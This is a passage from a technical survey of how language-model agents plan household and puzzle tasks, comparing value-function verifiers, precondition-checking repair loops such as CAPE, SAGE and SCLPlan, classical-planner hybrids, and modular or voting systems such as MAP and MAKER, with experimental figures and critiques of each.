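Sampling more candidates creates another problem, because choosing the highest estimate favours actions that the value function overrates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 8 equally good candidates is overrated by 1.4 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of 64 by 2.3. This is harmless when the candidates are equally good, but if the errors are largest for unusual movements, a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad movement with a high score.

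Kwok and colleagues observed this with V-GPS, an earlier value function trained on recorded robot data. They measured how far the chosen movement was from a human operator's in 1,000 recorded situations. V-GPS reduced the error at first, but its choices became worse with more than 8 candidates. On the real robot, OpenVLA with V-GPS and 10 candidates succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. The difference is two attempts out of 40, which is too small to show that V-GPS did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

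RoboMonkey's own verifier kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64, where it reduced the error by 21%. This test favours it, because its training rewarded the same similarity to human movements. Kwok and colleagues also trained a version to predict the size of the error directly instead of comparing pairs. The two did about equally well in familiar situations, but the one trained on pairs had 6% less error in new ones. Park and colleagues' verifier also improved with every increase up to 32 candidates, in tasks it had trained on. They report that it transferred to other types of task in the same simulator.

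Even an accurate value does not show why an action is likely to fail. If the door is closed, a score of 0.05 for grabbing the milk steers the agent towards another skill, but it gives the language model no information about the door. A failed precondition would identify the closed door as the fact that has to change.

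## Precondition checks and feedback from the environment

When a precondition check reports that the fridge is closed, the language model can add a step that opens it. Such checks make many more plans executable, and simple ones take almost no compute. They improve correctness less, because a plan can satisfy every rule and still do the wrong thing.

### The repair loop

Most of these systems follow the same four steps:

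1. The language model proposes an action or a whole plan.
2. A program checks the action against the current state, or the agent tries it.
3. If the action fails, the system adds the reason to the prompt.
4. The model writes a correction, and the loop returns to step 2 until the action succeeds or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

In the notation of the first section, an action *a* fails in state *s* when *s* lacks any of its preconditions, and the reason for the failure is the set of missing facts, Pre(*a*) \ *s*. For the grab in the closed-fridge plan, the only missing fact is open(fridge), so the system reports that fact.

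A check before execution needs the preconditions of each action and an accurate record of the current state. To check a whole plan in advance, it also needs the effects of each action to work out the state in which the next one would start. Detecting an error after execution requires none of these rules, only some way to notice the failure, such as a simulator's message, a camera or a person. Observation can also reveal failures that no rule describes, such as a carton slipping out of the gripper. But by then the agent has already acted, and a new plan cannot undo some effects, such as a broken glass.

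The table shows both kinds of feedback in the milk task.

| Proposed action | Check before execution | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| walk to fridge | passes | The agent reaches the fridge. |
| grab milk from fridge | fails: the fridge is closed | The agent does not try it. |
| open fridge | passes | The door opens. |
| grab milk from fridge | passes | The carton slips back onto the shelf, and a camera shows an empty hand. |
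| grab milk from fridge | passes | The agent is holding the milk. |
| walk to counter | passes | The agent reaches the counter. |
| put milk on counter | passes | The milk is on the counter. |

The precondition check prevents the attempt to reach through a closed door, but only the camera detects the slip. Without the camera, the program would record that the agent was holding the milk, as if the grab had succeeded, and would later allow the agent to put it down. Neither the check nor the camera detects the final mistake, putting the milk on the counter instead of the table, because the action itself succeeds. Detecting that mistake would require checking the goal, on(milk, table).

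Some environments report an error without explaining it. In ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks, a failed action may return only "Nothing happens". *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the agent is wrong about the state, so its action fails, and the message doesn't help it find out what it got wrong.

### Adding the error to the prompt

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) added a repair loop to semantic translation. After translating a step into an admissible action, it checks that action's preconditions against the current state of the environment. In one example, the plan put cereal in the pantry before picking it up. *CAPE* added "Error: I am not holding cereal" to the prompt, followed by "A correct step would be to:", and the model wrote "Grab cereal". The model never receives a list of the skills or their preconditions, so it has to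 infer the remedy from the error message.

The researchers varied how much the message contained. The shortest only reported a failure, and the longest also gave the action, the object and the unmet precondition. Some versions included three examples of errors with their corrections. One change concerned the translation score, which normally adds the similarity *C* between a phrase and an action to a weighted average log probability *P*. The new score multiplies the two parts:

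(*C* + 1)/2 × *e*^*P*

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a phrase must be both probable and close to an admissible action to score well.

One alternative, resampling, tries the model's other candidate actions until one can run, without using the error message. Another is a version of SayCan with a perfect value function, which uses VirtualHome's precondition checks. It scores at most 1,500 actions per step because VirtualHome has too many possible actions to score them all.

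The VirtualHome test used 100 tasks in seven homes, and five people judged each plan for half of the tasks. They saw a plan only up to the point where it could no longer run. The robot test used Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, on six tasks in two rooms.

| Method | VirtualHome, correct (%) | VirtualHome, executable (%) | Corrections per plan | Robot, correct (%) | Robot, executable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
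| Semantic translation | 38.15 | 72.52 | none | 16.67 | 41.64 |
| Resampling | 38.89 | 76.43 | 7.67 | 13.33 | 75.00 |
| SayCan with perfect checks | 28.89 | 100.00 | none | 28.33 | 83.33 |
| CAPE, failure only | 41.11 | 97.57 | 1.08 | 18.33 | 75.00 |
| CAPE, with cause | 42.59 | 98.29 | 0.72 | 31.67 | 100.00 |
| CAPE, with cause and examples | 47.04 | 98.57 | 0.89 | 45.00 | 100.00 |
| CAPE, with cause, examples and new score | 49.63 | 96.29 | 1.82 | 50.00 | 100.00 |

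In VirtualHome, telling the model that a step had failed produced nearly all of the gain in executability, and also telling it why added less than a point. The examples and the new score did more for correctness. Explaining the failure seems to have mattered more on the robot, but each method was tested on only 12 robot plans, so the difference between 75% and 100% is three plans.

SayCan's plans in VirtualHome always ran, but raters accepted fewer of its plans than those of any other method. Raman and colleagues explain that SayCan was often limited to actions that were possible but did not remove the obstacle, while the action that would have removed it had too low a probability. For example, an agent that needs milk from a closed fridge walks to the table without it because opening the fridge scored too low.

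Correctness on the robot was 28.33% with SayCan and 50.00% with CAPE, a relative increase that the abstract reports as 76.49%. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. CAPE assumes that someone has defined every skill's preconditions and that the robot always executes a skill successfully when its preconditions hold.

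### Observing the result of each action

Earlier systems relied more on observation than on rules. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) had the language model choose one skill at a time. Before the model chose the next skill, the system updated the prompt with a text report of what had happened. The report could include whether the last skill had succeeded, a description of the scene, or a person's answer to the model's question.

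They tested the first two kinds with a simulated arm that arranged blocks and bowls while random disturbances interfered with its movements. The arm attempted each of eight tasks 50 times, and ordinary programs generated the reports. The average success rate was 38.0% with only a list of the objects. It rose to 43.0% when a report of whether the last action had worked was added, and to 50.8% when that report was replaced with a list of the subgoals achieved so far.

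The subgoal list helped most with building towers. In the task of stacking all the blocks, success rose from 4% with the object list to 10% with success reports and 26% with the subgoal list. A report on the last action doesn't show that a block placed earlier has fallen off. Success reports slightly lowered the results on two of the eight tasks.

*ReAct* (2022) introduced a loop, used by many later agents, in which the model can produce free text, called *thoughts*, as well as actions. A thought such as "the fridge is closed, so I need to open it" doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the prompt and can influence the next action. In the original experiments, combining reasoning and acting worked better than either alone when the prompt contained a few examples.

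*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation. It concluded that the gains in ALFWorld came from examples that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected the results.

Newer models do much better with the same loop. Yuan and colleagues ran ReAct on 134 ALFWorld tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 35.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 86.6%. Adding written rules, a record of the current state and memories of earlier runs to the prompt raised the rates to 59.7% and 98.5%. For the Llama model, the rules alone accounted for 14.9 points of the gain.

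Some of those rules contradict common sense. In ALFWorld, heating food is a single action, and the agent is still holding the food afterwards. A model that plans as a person would, by putting the food in the microwave first, gets this wrong. Even a strong model may therefore need to be given the rules.

### SAGE: a rule-based gate and local repair

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, September 2026) checks each action against explicit rules before execution and, after a failure, rewrites only part of the plan. Its symbolic state has five fields, for where the agent has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. The main rules are:

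- To pick something up, the agent must have found an object and be holding nothing.
- To place something, it must be holding an object and have arrived at the right location.
- To open, close or switch something on or off, it must have found that object.
- To put something into a container, the container must be open.

Each violation has a type, such as a placement at the wrong location, and a program turns it into a short message for the model. The checker is about 250 lines of Python, makes no calls to a language model, and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

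To write a plan, SAGE retrieves similar tasks from memory and has the model divide the new task into two to five subgoals. The model then writes the steps for the first subgoal, and the checker works through them, updating the symbolic state after each. If a step breaks a rule, the model revises that subgoal's steps. SAGE then carries the updated state into the next subgoal.

When a step fails during execution, SAGE replays the completed steps through its rules to reconstruct the current state. It then finds the subgoal that contains the failed step, and the model rewrites the remaining steps in that subgoal. For example, a plan for the milk task might have the subgoals "get the milk" and "put the milk on the table". If the grab fails, the model rewrites the remaining steps for getting the milk and keeps the steps for putting it on the table.

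This repair takes at most two model calls, but it works only if the later steps are still suitable afterwards and the reconstructed state is correct. If somebody else has taken the milk out of the fridge, replaying the agent's own actions will not reveal it.

Bui and colleagues tested the gate by adding it to four planners and measuring how many of their steps the AI2-THOR simulator accepted. The simulator does not use SAGE's rules, so its results are better evidence than the checker's own score.

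| Planner | Increase in the share of steps accepted |
|---|---|
| Direct (whole plan in one call) | 0.107 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning before the plan) | 0.081 |
| Hierarchical (subgoals, then steps) | 0.041 |
| SAGE | 0.016 |

Only the increase for the direct planner is statistically significant. The other planners made fewer invalid moves, so the gate had fewer to block. The gate blocked 206 actions across four models and 38 tasks.

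The SAGE experiments tested recovery by causing one failure in the middle of each task. Every method recovered every time, but SAGE needed an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned the whole task. With harder tasks included, those methods needed 2.4 to 3.3 times as many calls as SAGE. Overall, however, SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens as the direct planner.

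The evidence that SAGE completes more tasks is weaker. The researchers found the automatic goal checks unreliable, and one check accepted only 8% of the reference plans. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, therefore judged 72 results without knowing which method had produced them. They accepted 53% of SAGE's results, 40% of the direct planner's and 28% of the hierarchical planner's.

For most comparisons, the paper uses *completeness*, the share of a task's required objects that the plan touches. This measure is generous, because a plan can touch every object and still leave them in the wrong places. On the standard set of 75 tasks, SAGE tied with the strongest alternatives. The strong methods all had perfect scores in 52% of cases, which left little room for any method to stand out.

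The researchers then combined single tasks into 74 harder ones, each with two or three goals. The table shows completeness on these tasks. The middle column gives results for a hierarchical planner that also receives example plans.

| Model | Direct | Hierarchical with examples | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.902 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.629 | 0.499 | 0.728 |
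| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.570 | 0.824 | 0.880 |

SAGE outperformed every baseline with all four models. The paper reports leads of 0.06 to 0.23 over the hierarchical planner, which it calls the strongest baseline. With Llama 3.2, however, the direct planner did better than the hierarchical one, so SAGE's lead over the best baseline for each model ranges from 0.06 to 0.12.

The most informative test used the VirtualHome part of the Embodied Agent Interface, which has its own rules and scoring. Across 305 tasks, the checker reduced additional steps for every model. It raised executability by about 3.6 points for the 3B and 7B models and lowered it by 1.5 points for the 14B model. Correctness did not change. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the checker would help a leading model.

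### Tracing a failure to its cause

SAGE rewrites steps from the point of failure onwards, but the cause may lie further back. In *SDA-PLANNER*, Shen, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that fails to pick up a tomato at step 7 because it has been holding a pan since step 3. Their system finds the source of such an error by searching for the last moment when the missing fact stopped being true:

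*t*(source) = the largest *t* < *t*(error) for which the fact held after step *t* − 1 but not after step *t*

In the example, the missing fact is that the agent's hand is empty, and the source is step 3. The system rewrites steps 2 to 8, since step 2 only served to find the pan and step 8 also involves the tomato. The language model suggests corrective actions, and a search program combines them with the original ones and keeps only sequences in which every precondition holds. The agent then closes the fridge and puts down the pan to undo what it did after step 2, and carries out the new steps. It skips actions it has already done and can't reverse.

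If the rules show no missing precondition, the system assumes that the environment does not match the plan and replans from the current step.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system succeeded in 41.27% of tasks in ALFRED, a set of household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar rooms. A planner that replaced only the remaining steps succeeded in 35.66%, and one that started again with a new plan succeeded in 39.31%. The last figure overstates how well starting again would work in a real kitchen, because the test reset the room before each new plan and a real kitchen can't be reset. The results support tracing errors backwards, but they come from a single run with an older model.

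### Switching between a classical planner and a language model

A component other than the language model can generate the correction. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCLPlan, which uses a classical planner whenever it can. The language model writes the goal in PDDL, and the planner searches for a complete plan. If the planner finds none, or if an action fails unexpectedly, the language model chooses the next action in a ReAct loop.

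The classical planner then checks that action by treating its preconditions as a goal. If they already hold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the planner looks for steps that would make them true. For example, if the model proposes grabbing the milk from a closed fridge, the planner inserts "open fridge" without querying the model again.

| Test | ReAct alone (%) | With precondition checks (%) | Full SCLPlan (%) |
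|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 35.1 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, GPT-4o | 61.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| AI2-THOR, 16 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 6.2 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| AI2-THOR, 16 tasks, GPT-4o | 31.2 | 75.0 | 93.8 |
| Spot robot, 10 tasks, GPT-4o | 50 | 70 | 100 |

Precondition checks produced most of the improvement in the simulators. The classical planner supplied 77% to 81% of the actions in ALFWorld but only 2% to 6% in AI2-THOR, where the researchers wrote tasks such as "Cook an egg" for an agent with no cooking action. On the robot, the classical planner alone completed 3 of the 10 tasks. In one task, a person would hand over a bag only in exchange for a drink, a condition that someone writing a domain file could hardly anticipate.

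The AI2-THOR and robot tests are small, and in the simulators SCLPlan read the true state directly. SCLPlan also depends on the goal that the language model writes. When the classical planner finds a plan and every action runs, SCLPlan marks the task complete, even if the goal was wrong.

### Classical planners and external critics

LLM+P leaves all of the planning to a classical planner. A human expert writes the domain file, the language model turns each request into a problem file, and the planner searches for a solution. The model then translates the solution into English. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 140 problems in seven domains. With one worked example, GPT-4 alone solved 24 of them and LLM+P solved 97. LLM+P solved none without the example.

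LLM+P solved all 20 problems about mixing cocktails and all 20 about moving objects with grippers, but none of the 20 about painting floor tiles. The strongest language models can now rival conventional planners, so the main reasons to use LLM+P are that its planner costs little to run and guarantees plans that are valid for the files it receives.

The planner's guarantee does not cover the translation. *LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) reports that a Llama model running LLM+P often replaced defined terms with undefined ones, writing `on` for `on-state`, or `off` for `(not (on-state))`. In three sets of household tasks, LLM+P solved 7%, 33% and 30%, compared with 47%, 39% and 44% when the model wrote the plan directly. Translation errors are probably why LLM+P did worse. An undefined term stops the planner, but if the model uses defined terms to state the wrong goal,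 such as `on(milk, counter)`, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong task.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework in which the language model generates candidate plans and external programs called critics evaluate them. If a critic rejects a plan, the model receives the critic's reasons and tries again. For example, if a plan includes grabbing an item from a closed fridge without opening it first, a critic would reject that step and report that the door is closed.

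When its critics are sound verifiers, LLM-Modulo accepts only plans that are valid under the verifiers' rules. It may still return nothing, because the critics can accept only plans that the model proposes. Many classical planners are also guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, given enough time. The argument for LLM-Modulo is that a language model can suggest plans for problems too large for a classical planner to search or too hard to express in its notation.

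The critics have to be external because experiments have found that language models are unreliable judges of their own plans. Sometimes a person acts as the critic without anyone noticing. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) observes that some claims about planning ability depend on a person repeating the prompt until they like the plan.

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, object that external feedback takes a lot of computing and careful design. They developed AoT+, a prompting method that lets a model plan without such feedback, and report that it outperformed both earlier methods and people on planning benchmarks. This result weakens the claim that models need critics to plan well. But the method doesn't replace the guarantee that external checks provide, which matters most when a single invalid action would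 do damage.

### Where the rules come from and what they leave out

Handwritten rules are manageable for an interface with a dozen actions. The same rules may work in a different kitchen, but a new kind of action requires new ones. An incorrect rule can also be worse than a model's occasional mistake. Yuan and colleagues warn that it will cause the same error every time, and that the cause may be hard to find because their system lets rules override remembered experience.

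A language model can write the checker's rules instead. Shen and colleagues had a model list each action's effects and then its preconditions. However, the checker may then miss the same conditions as the planner. Models tend to omit facts about an object's state when they write preconditions, and a checker without a rule that the door must be open would allow grabbing an item from a closed fridge.

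A program can also learn the rules from experience. Bui and colleagues recorded the state before each action and whether the action succeeded, then used a program to infer the preconditions. The program recovered 14 of 16 handwritten rules in the original AI2-THOR rooms and 13 of 16 in unfamiliar houses. This method needs failures as well as successes, and failures do little harm in a simulator but can break real dishes.

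*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) uses a checker only during training. The checker finds the first invalid step in each training plan, and the system adds a short example of the correct behaviour to the prompt. It uses the first error because an invalid action leaves the next state undefined, so later errors may only be consequences of the first. On a small grid with two rooms, corrections from 60 training problems raised the share of valid plans from 40% to 89%. These corrections took up about 2,000 characters, while a prompt with 20,000 characters of complete solutions produced only 21% valid plans. An agent would still carry out the remaining 11% of plans, which were invalid, because there is no checker after training to reject them.

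Even with correct rules, a precondition check can give the wrong answer if the system has the wrong facts about its environment. In half of their simulated tasks, Onishchenko and colleagues moved objects after recording where they were. Their system treats remembered positions as guesses until the camera confirms them, and inserts missing steps such as opening a container. In VirtualHome, with Llama 3.2, it completed 60% of tasks, compared with 39% for the best method that relied on the old record. When the researchers replaced the vision model's reports with the true positions, success rose to 92%. On 29 office tasks without moved objects, switching off the automatic corrections cut success from 62% to 24%.

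Even perfect rules and perfect vision guarantee only what the rules and the goal describe, so they do not prevent latent failures such as leaving the fridge open. There is evidence that repair loops can make these failures more common.

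## Dividing planning among separate modules

A language model that gets 99% of its steps right fails at most long plans. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the plan, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 99%, the probability of success is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

One way to reduce planning errors is to split planning into small jobs and give each to a *module*, usually a separate call to a language model with its own prompt. Another module can check the result, or several calls can do the same job and vote on the answer. Modules clearly improved GPT-4's planning, and in 2025 a system that voted on every move of a puzzle made more than a million moves without an error. But systems of several communicating models have usually done no better than a single model that uses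 the same amount of computation.

### Voting on each step

Suppose a system asks for every step three times and takes the majority answer. At least two of the three answers are right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is 99.97% when *p* is 99%. Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises from 37% to 97%.

This assumes that the three answers go wrong independently. In practice, the same prompt often leads a model to the same mistake. The last column of the table shows the results if half of the errors are random and the other half occur on steps that the model always gets wrong.

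| Steps in the plan | One answer per step (%) | Vote of three, independent errors (%) | Vote of three, half the errors shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 99.7 | 95 |
| 100 | 37 | 97 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 74 | 0.6 |

Voting removes nearly all random slips, but it doesn't correct shared errors, and it makes results worse when the wrong answer is the more common one. If a model at a closed fridge proposes grabbing the milk 60% of the time and opening the door 40% of the time, a majority vote of three proposals picks grabbing the milk 65% of the time, and more votes raise that figure further. Many planning errors are of this kind. All 18 models in the Embodied Agent Interface study left the same fact out of the goal for cleaning sneakers, so a vote among them would have left it out too.

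The formula *p*ⁿ also underestimates how often agents succeed when they can recover from errors. A failed grab wastes only one attempt if the agent then opens the door and tries again. The formula fits plans that run without feedback and actions that the agent cannot undo.

### The Modular Agentic Planner

Language models often propose moves that they can recognise as invalid. Momennejad and colleagues (2023) found that models planned routes between rooms that had no connecting door, but correctly identified the same routes as invalid when asked about them separately. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes a system based on this observation, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). Each of its six modules is the same language model with different instructions and, in most of the tests, two or three examples.

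| Module | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | the current state and the goal | a subgoal on the way to the goal |
| Actor | the state and the subgoal | two possible actions |
| Monitor | the state and a proposed action | a verdict on whether the action is valid, with reasons if it is not |
| Predictor | the state and an accepted action | the state that would follow |
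| Evaluator | a predicted state and the goal | an estimate of how many steps remain |
| Orchestrator | a state and the subgoal | a verdict on whether the subgoal is complete |

Mondal and colleagues tested MAP mainly on puzzles. Applied to the milk task, with the agent standing at the closed fridge, it would choose an action like this:

1. The TaskDecomposer sets the subgoal of holding the milk.
2. The Actor proposes "grab milk from fridge" and "open fridge".
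3. The Monitor accepts "open fridge" but rejects the grab, and reports that the door is closed. The Actor proposes "walk to table" instead, and the Monitor accepts it.
4. The Predictor describes the state after each accepted action. In one the fridge is open, and in the other the agent is at the table.
5. The modules repeat steps 2 to 4 from each predicted state. After "open fridge", the agent can grab the milk. After "walk to table", it can at best walk back.
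6. The Evaluator estimates the remaining steps. Opening the fridge and grabbing the milk leaves none, while walking to the table and back leaves two.
7. MAP adds "open fridge" to the plan. The Orchestrator finds that the agent is not yet holding the milk, so the search starts again from the predicted state.

This is a *tree search*, because each action branches into several possible next actions. MAP considers two actions at each of two levels.

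MAP completes the whole plan before the agent acts, so the Predictor takes the place of a simulator. The Monitor checks proposed actions against the rules, as a precondition checker would, but it is a language model and can be wrong. If the Monitor accepts none of the Actor's proposals within ten rounds, MAP uses the last one anyway.

### What each module contributed

The most detailed test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time to rebuild the stack on another peg, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues disguised the puzzle as numbers in three lists, so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the original. The table gives results for 24 problems with three disks. In *debate*, several copies of the model discuss an answer. *Tree of thoughts* is an earlier search method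 with fewer modules.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Problems solved (%) | Invalid moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 11 | 30 |
| Two worked examples | 46 | 12 |
| Chain of thought | 42 | 22 |
| Debate | 25 | 24 |
| Tree of thoughts | 6 | 14 |
| MAP | 74 | 0 |
| MAP without the TaskDecomposer | 50 | 0 |
| MAP without tree search | 32 | 0 |
| MAP without the Monitor | 27 | 31 |

The Monitor made the plans executable. Without it, 31% of moves were invalid, about the same share as for GPT-4 with instructions alone. But valid moves were not enough to solve the puzzle. MAP without tree search also made no invalid moves, yet it solved only 32% of the problems. On problems with four disks, the complete system again made no invalid moves but solved only 24%, while the other methods solved at most 5%.

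Mondal and colleagues call the Monitor the most important module. But the difference between removing the Monitor and removing the search is only five percentage points, or about one problem in 24, which is too small to show clearly which matters more.

Dividing planning among modules makes failures easier to trace. In one run, MAP failed on six problems. All six plans included moves that made no progress, five returned to an earlier state, and two had a poor subgoal. The Actor and the Evaluator made mistakes in every failed problem, while the Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made none.

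MAP's TaskDecomposer prompt also explained a known strategy for the puzzle, which the other methods were not given. The strategy starts with the largest disk. Before that disk can move into place, the smaller disks in its way must go to another peg, and the same reasoning then applies to them. When given the same strategy, chain of thought solved 50% of the problems instead of 42%, which reduced MAP's lead from 32 percentage points to 24.

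On PlanBench, a collection of formal planning problems, MAP solved 24% of the Logistics problems and 27.4% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, compared with 17% and 10.6% for chain of thought. Mondal and colleagues ran MAP without tree search, which required too much computation on problems of this size. For Mystery Blocksworld they also left out the TaskDecomposer, so the gain there did not come from search or subgoals.

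MAP did not improve results on every task. In one route-finding task, the researchers changed the rewards after describing the problem. MAP solved 48% of the problems, and GPT-4 with worked examples solved 54%.

### The cost of the modules

The original version of MAP made an average of 149 model calls per three-disk problem, although the shortest solutions averaged fewer than five moves. The Monitor alone accounted for 46 of these calls. A version that reused stored answers for repeated prompts made 42 calls and performed just as well.

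| Method | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two worked examples | 1 | 811 | 190 | 46 |
| Tree of thoughts | 46 | 26,650 | 7,524 | 6 |
| MAP | 149 | 109,090 | 14,544 | 74 |
| MAP, reusing answers | 42 | 47,242 | 2,766 | 77 |

Tree of thoughts made about as many calls as the cheaper version of MAP but solved far fewer problems, so the number of calls alone cannot explain MAP's success. Mondal and colleagues did not run the tougher comparison of sampling 42 complete plans from GPT-4 and taking the most common one.

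*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a later version of the paper, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Its abstract describes the same system and the same kinds of task. In a talk on the work, Momennejad repeats the rise from 11% to 74% on the Tower of Hanoi and says that other methods make up to 31% invalid moves. The tables in the earlier paper show up to 50%, for GPT-4 given only instructions on four-disk problems.

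All of these scores are now out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved most of a much harder set of disguised planning tasks on its own.

### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi is useful for studying long plans because *D* disks need at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks increased. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) disputes that this shows a built-in limit on reasoning and attributes much of the collapse to the experiment's setup.

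Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided long answers by using separate model calls for every move. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returns one move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same one-step method on two puzzles and explains that it helps because each call's prompt leaves out the earlier text, so old mistakes and irrelevant details cannot build up there.

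MAKER continues to sample answers for a step until one has *k* more votes than any other. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The formula comes from pairing each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with the sequence made by swapping its right and wrong votes. In the swapped sequence, the wrong answer wins with *k* more votes than the right one, so the sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the original.

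Slightly increasing *k*, the required lead in votes, makes a long plan much more likely to succeed. If each answer is 99.9% accurate, the chance of making a million correct moves is effectively zero without voting, about 35% with a lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a plan ten times as long needs slightly more votes per step.

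Voting works much less well when each answer covers a long stretch of the plan. If each answer contained 1,000 moves, few would be correct throughout, and the system would have to sample many more to find some that agreed. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

The researchers ran MAKER with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and required a lead of three votes to choose each move. MAKER made more than three million calls to the model and got every move right. Larger reasoning models were not clearly more accurate on single moves and would have cost more.

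### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER discards any answer that is malformed or longer than about 750 tokens, whereas most methods for correcting wording try to recover the intended action from a malformed answer. Meyerson and colleagues found that a formatting mistake was often a sign of faulty reasoning. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers, but about 1 in 10 for answers of more than 700 tokens.

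So few answers were this long that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did reduce shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when long answers were allowed and the parser repaired mistakes. Discarding the suspicious answers removed some of these cases.

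One step still took 18 votes. The model had to move disk 2, which was at the top of a peg. In the wrong answers that the researchers published, it overlooked disk 2 and moved disk 13 instead. One of these answers treated disk 14 as the top disk, apparently because it came first in the list, although the list ran from bottom to top. The right answer eventually won, but if the wrong one had been slightly more common, voting would probably have chosen it and ruined the whole solution.

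### What the puzzle supplied in advance

The prompt gave the model a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. These two rules determine every move, so the model had nothing left to plan. A short program could follow them without error and with almost no computation.

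Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *insight*, which is finding a strategy, from *execution*, which is following it, and say that their experiment tests execution. Execution is still a problem, since models make mistakes when following instructions they have been given.

The puzzle is also easy to split into separate calls, because the position of the disks contains everything that the next call needs and the system can compare two answers exactly. A household task has neither property. If a call receives only "the fridge is open", its input doesn't show whether the agent opened the fridge or found it that way, and so whether the agent should shut it again. "Get the milk" and "take the milk out" are votes for the same action in different words, so the system would have to translate them into admissible actions before comparing them.

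In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to split multiplications into simpler ones, and the system chose each split and each answer by vote. With enough votes, it solved all of the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This suggests that a model can find useful ways to split up problems in arithmetic, where such methods are well known.

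### Subgoals can be as hard as actions

Dividing a task helps only if dividing it is easier than doing it whole. Li and colleagues found that writing subgoals was about as difficult as writing actions, even though a search program filled in the actions between the subgoals. The result varied by simulator. In VirtualHome, GPT-4o reached the goal in about 88% of tasks when it wrote subgoals and 71.5% when it wrote actions. In BEHAVIOR, its two scores were almost equal, and two other models did worse with subgoals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 60% with actions to 39% with subgoals, and o1-preview fell from 81% to at most 60%.

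A likely reason is that subgoals must still be put in the right order. In one BEHAVIOR task, a model planned to put the first of three boards next to the second, and then the second next to the third. Moving the second board undid the first subgoal. A planner that works on one subgoal at a time would not detect this unless something rechecked the earlier subgoals.

Modules can also pass errors on. Li and colleagues connected the modules they had tested separately, so that each one worked from the previous one's output. The connected system's plans were about as executable as before, but errors accumulated. This could happen if an early module misreads the goal, because a Monitor that checks each action against the rules will accept a valid plan for the wrong task.

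Each module also adds delay. *Generative AI in Embodied Systems* (2025) measured how long such systems take and found that the delays added up from one module to the next. One system, CoELA, wrote a message to the other agents at every step before deciding what to do, but sent one in only 20% of the steps. The paper recommends making one high-level plan for several actions instead of planning before each one. This saves time, but the agent relies longer on a plan that may be out of date.

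### Comparisons at equal cost

A system that makes 40 calls should be compared with a single model that also gets 40 tries, or an equally long time to reason. Many studies have instead compared such systems with one quick answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of systems in which several language models communicate. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where such a system had beaten a single answer from one model, the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single model could answer several times. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or a similar budget.

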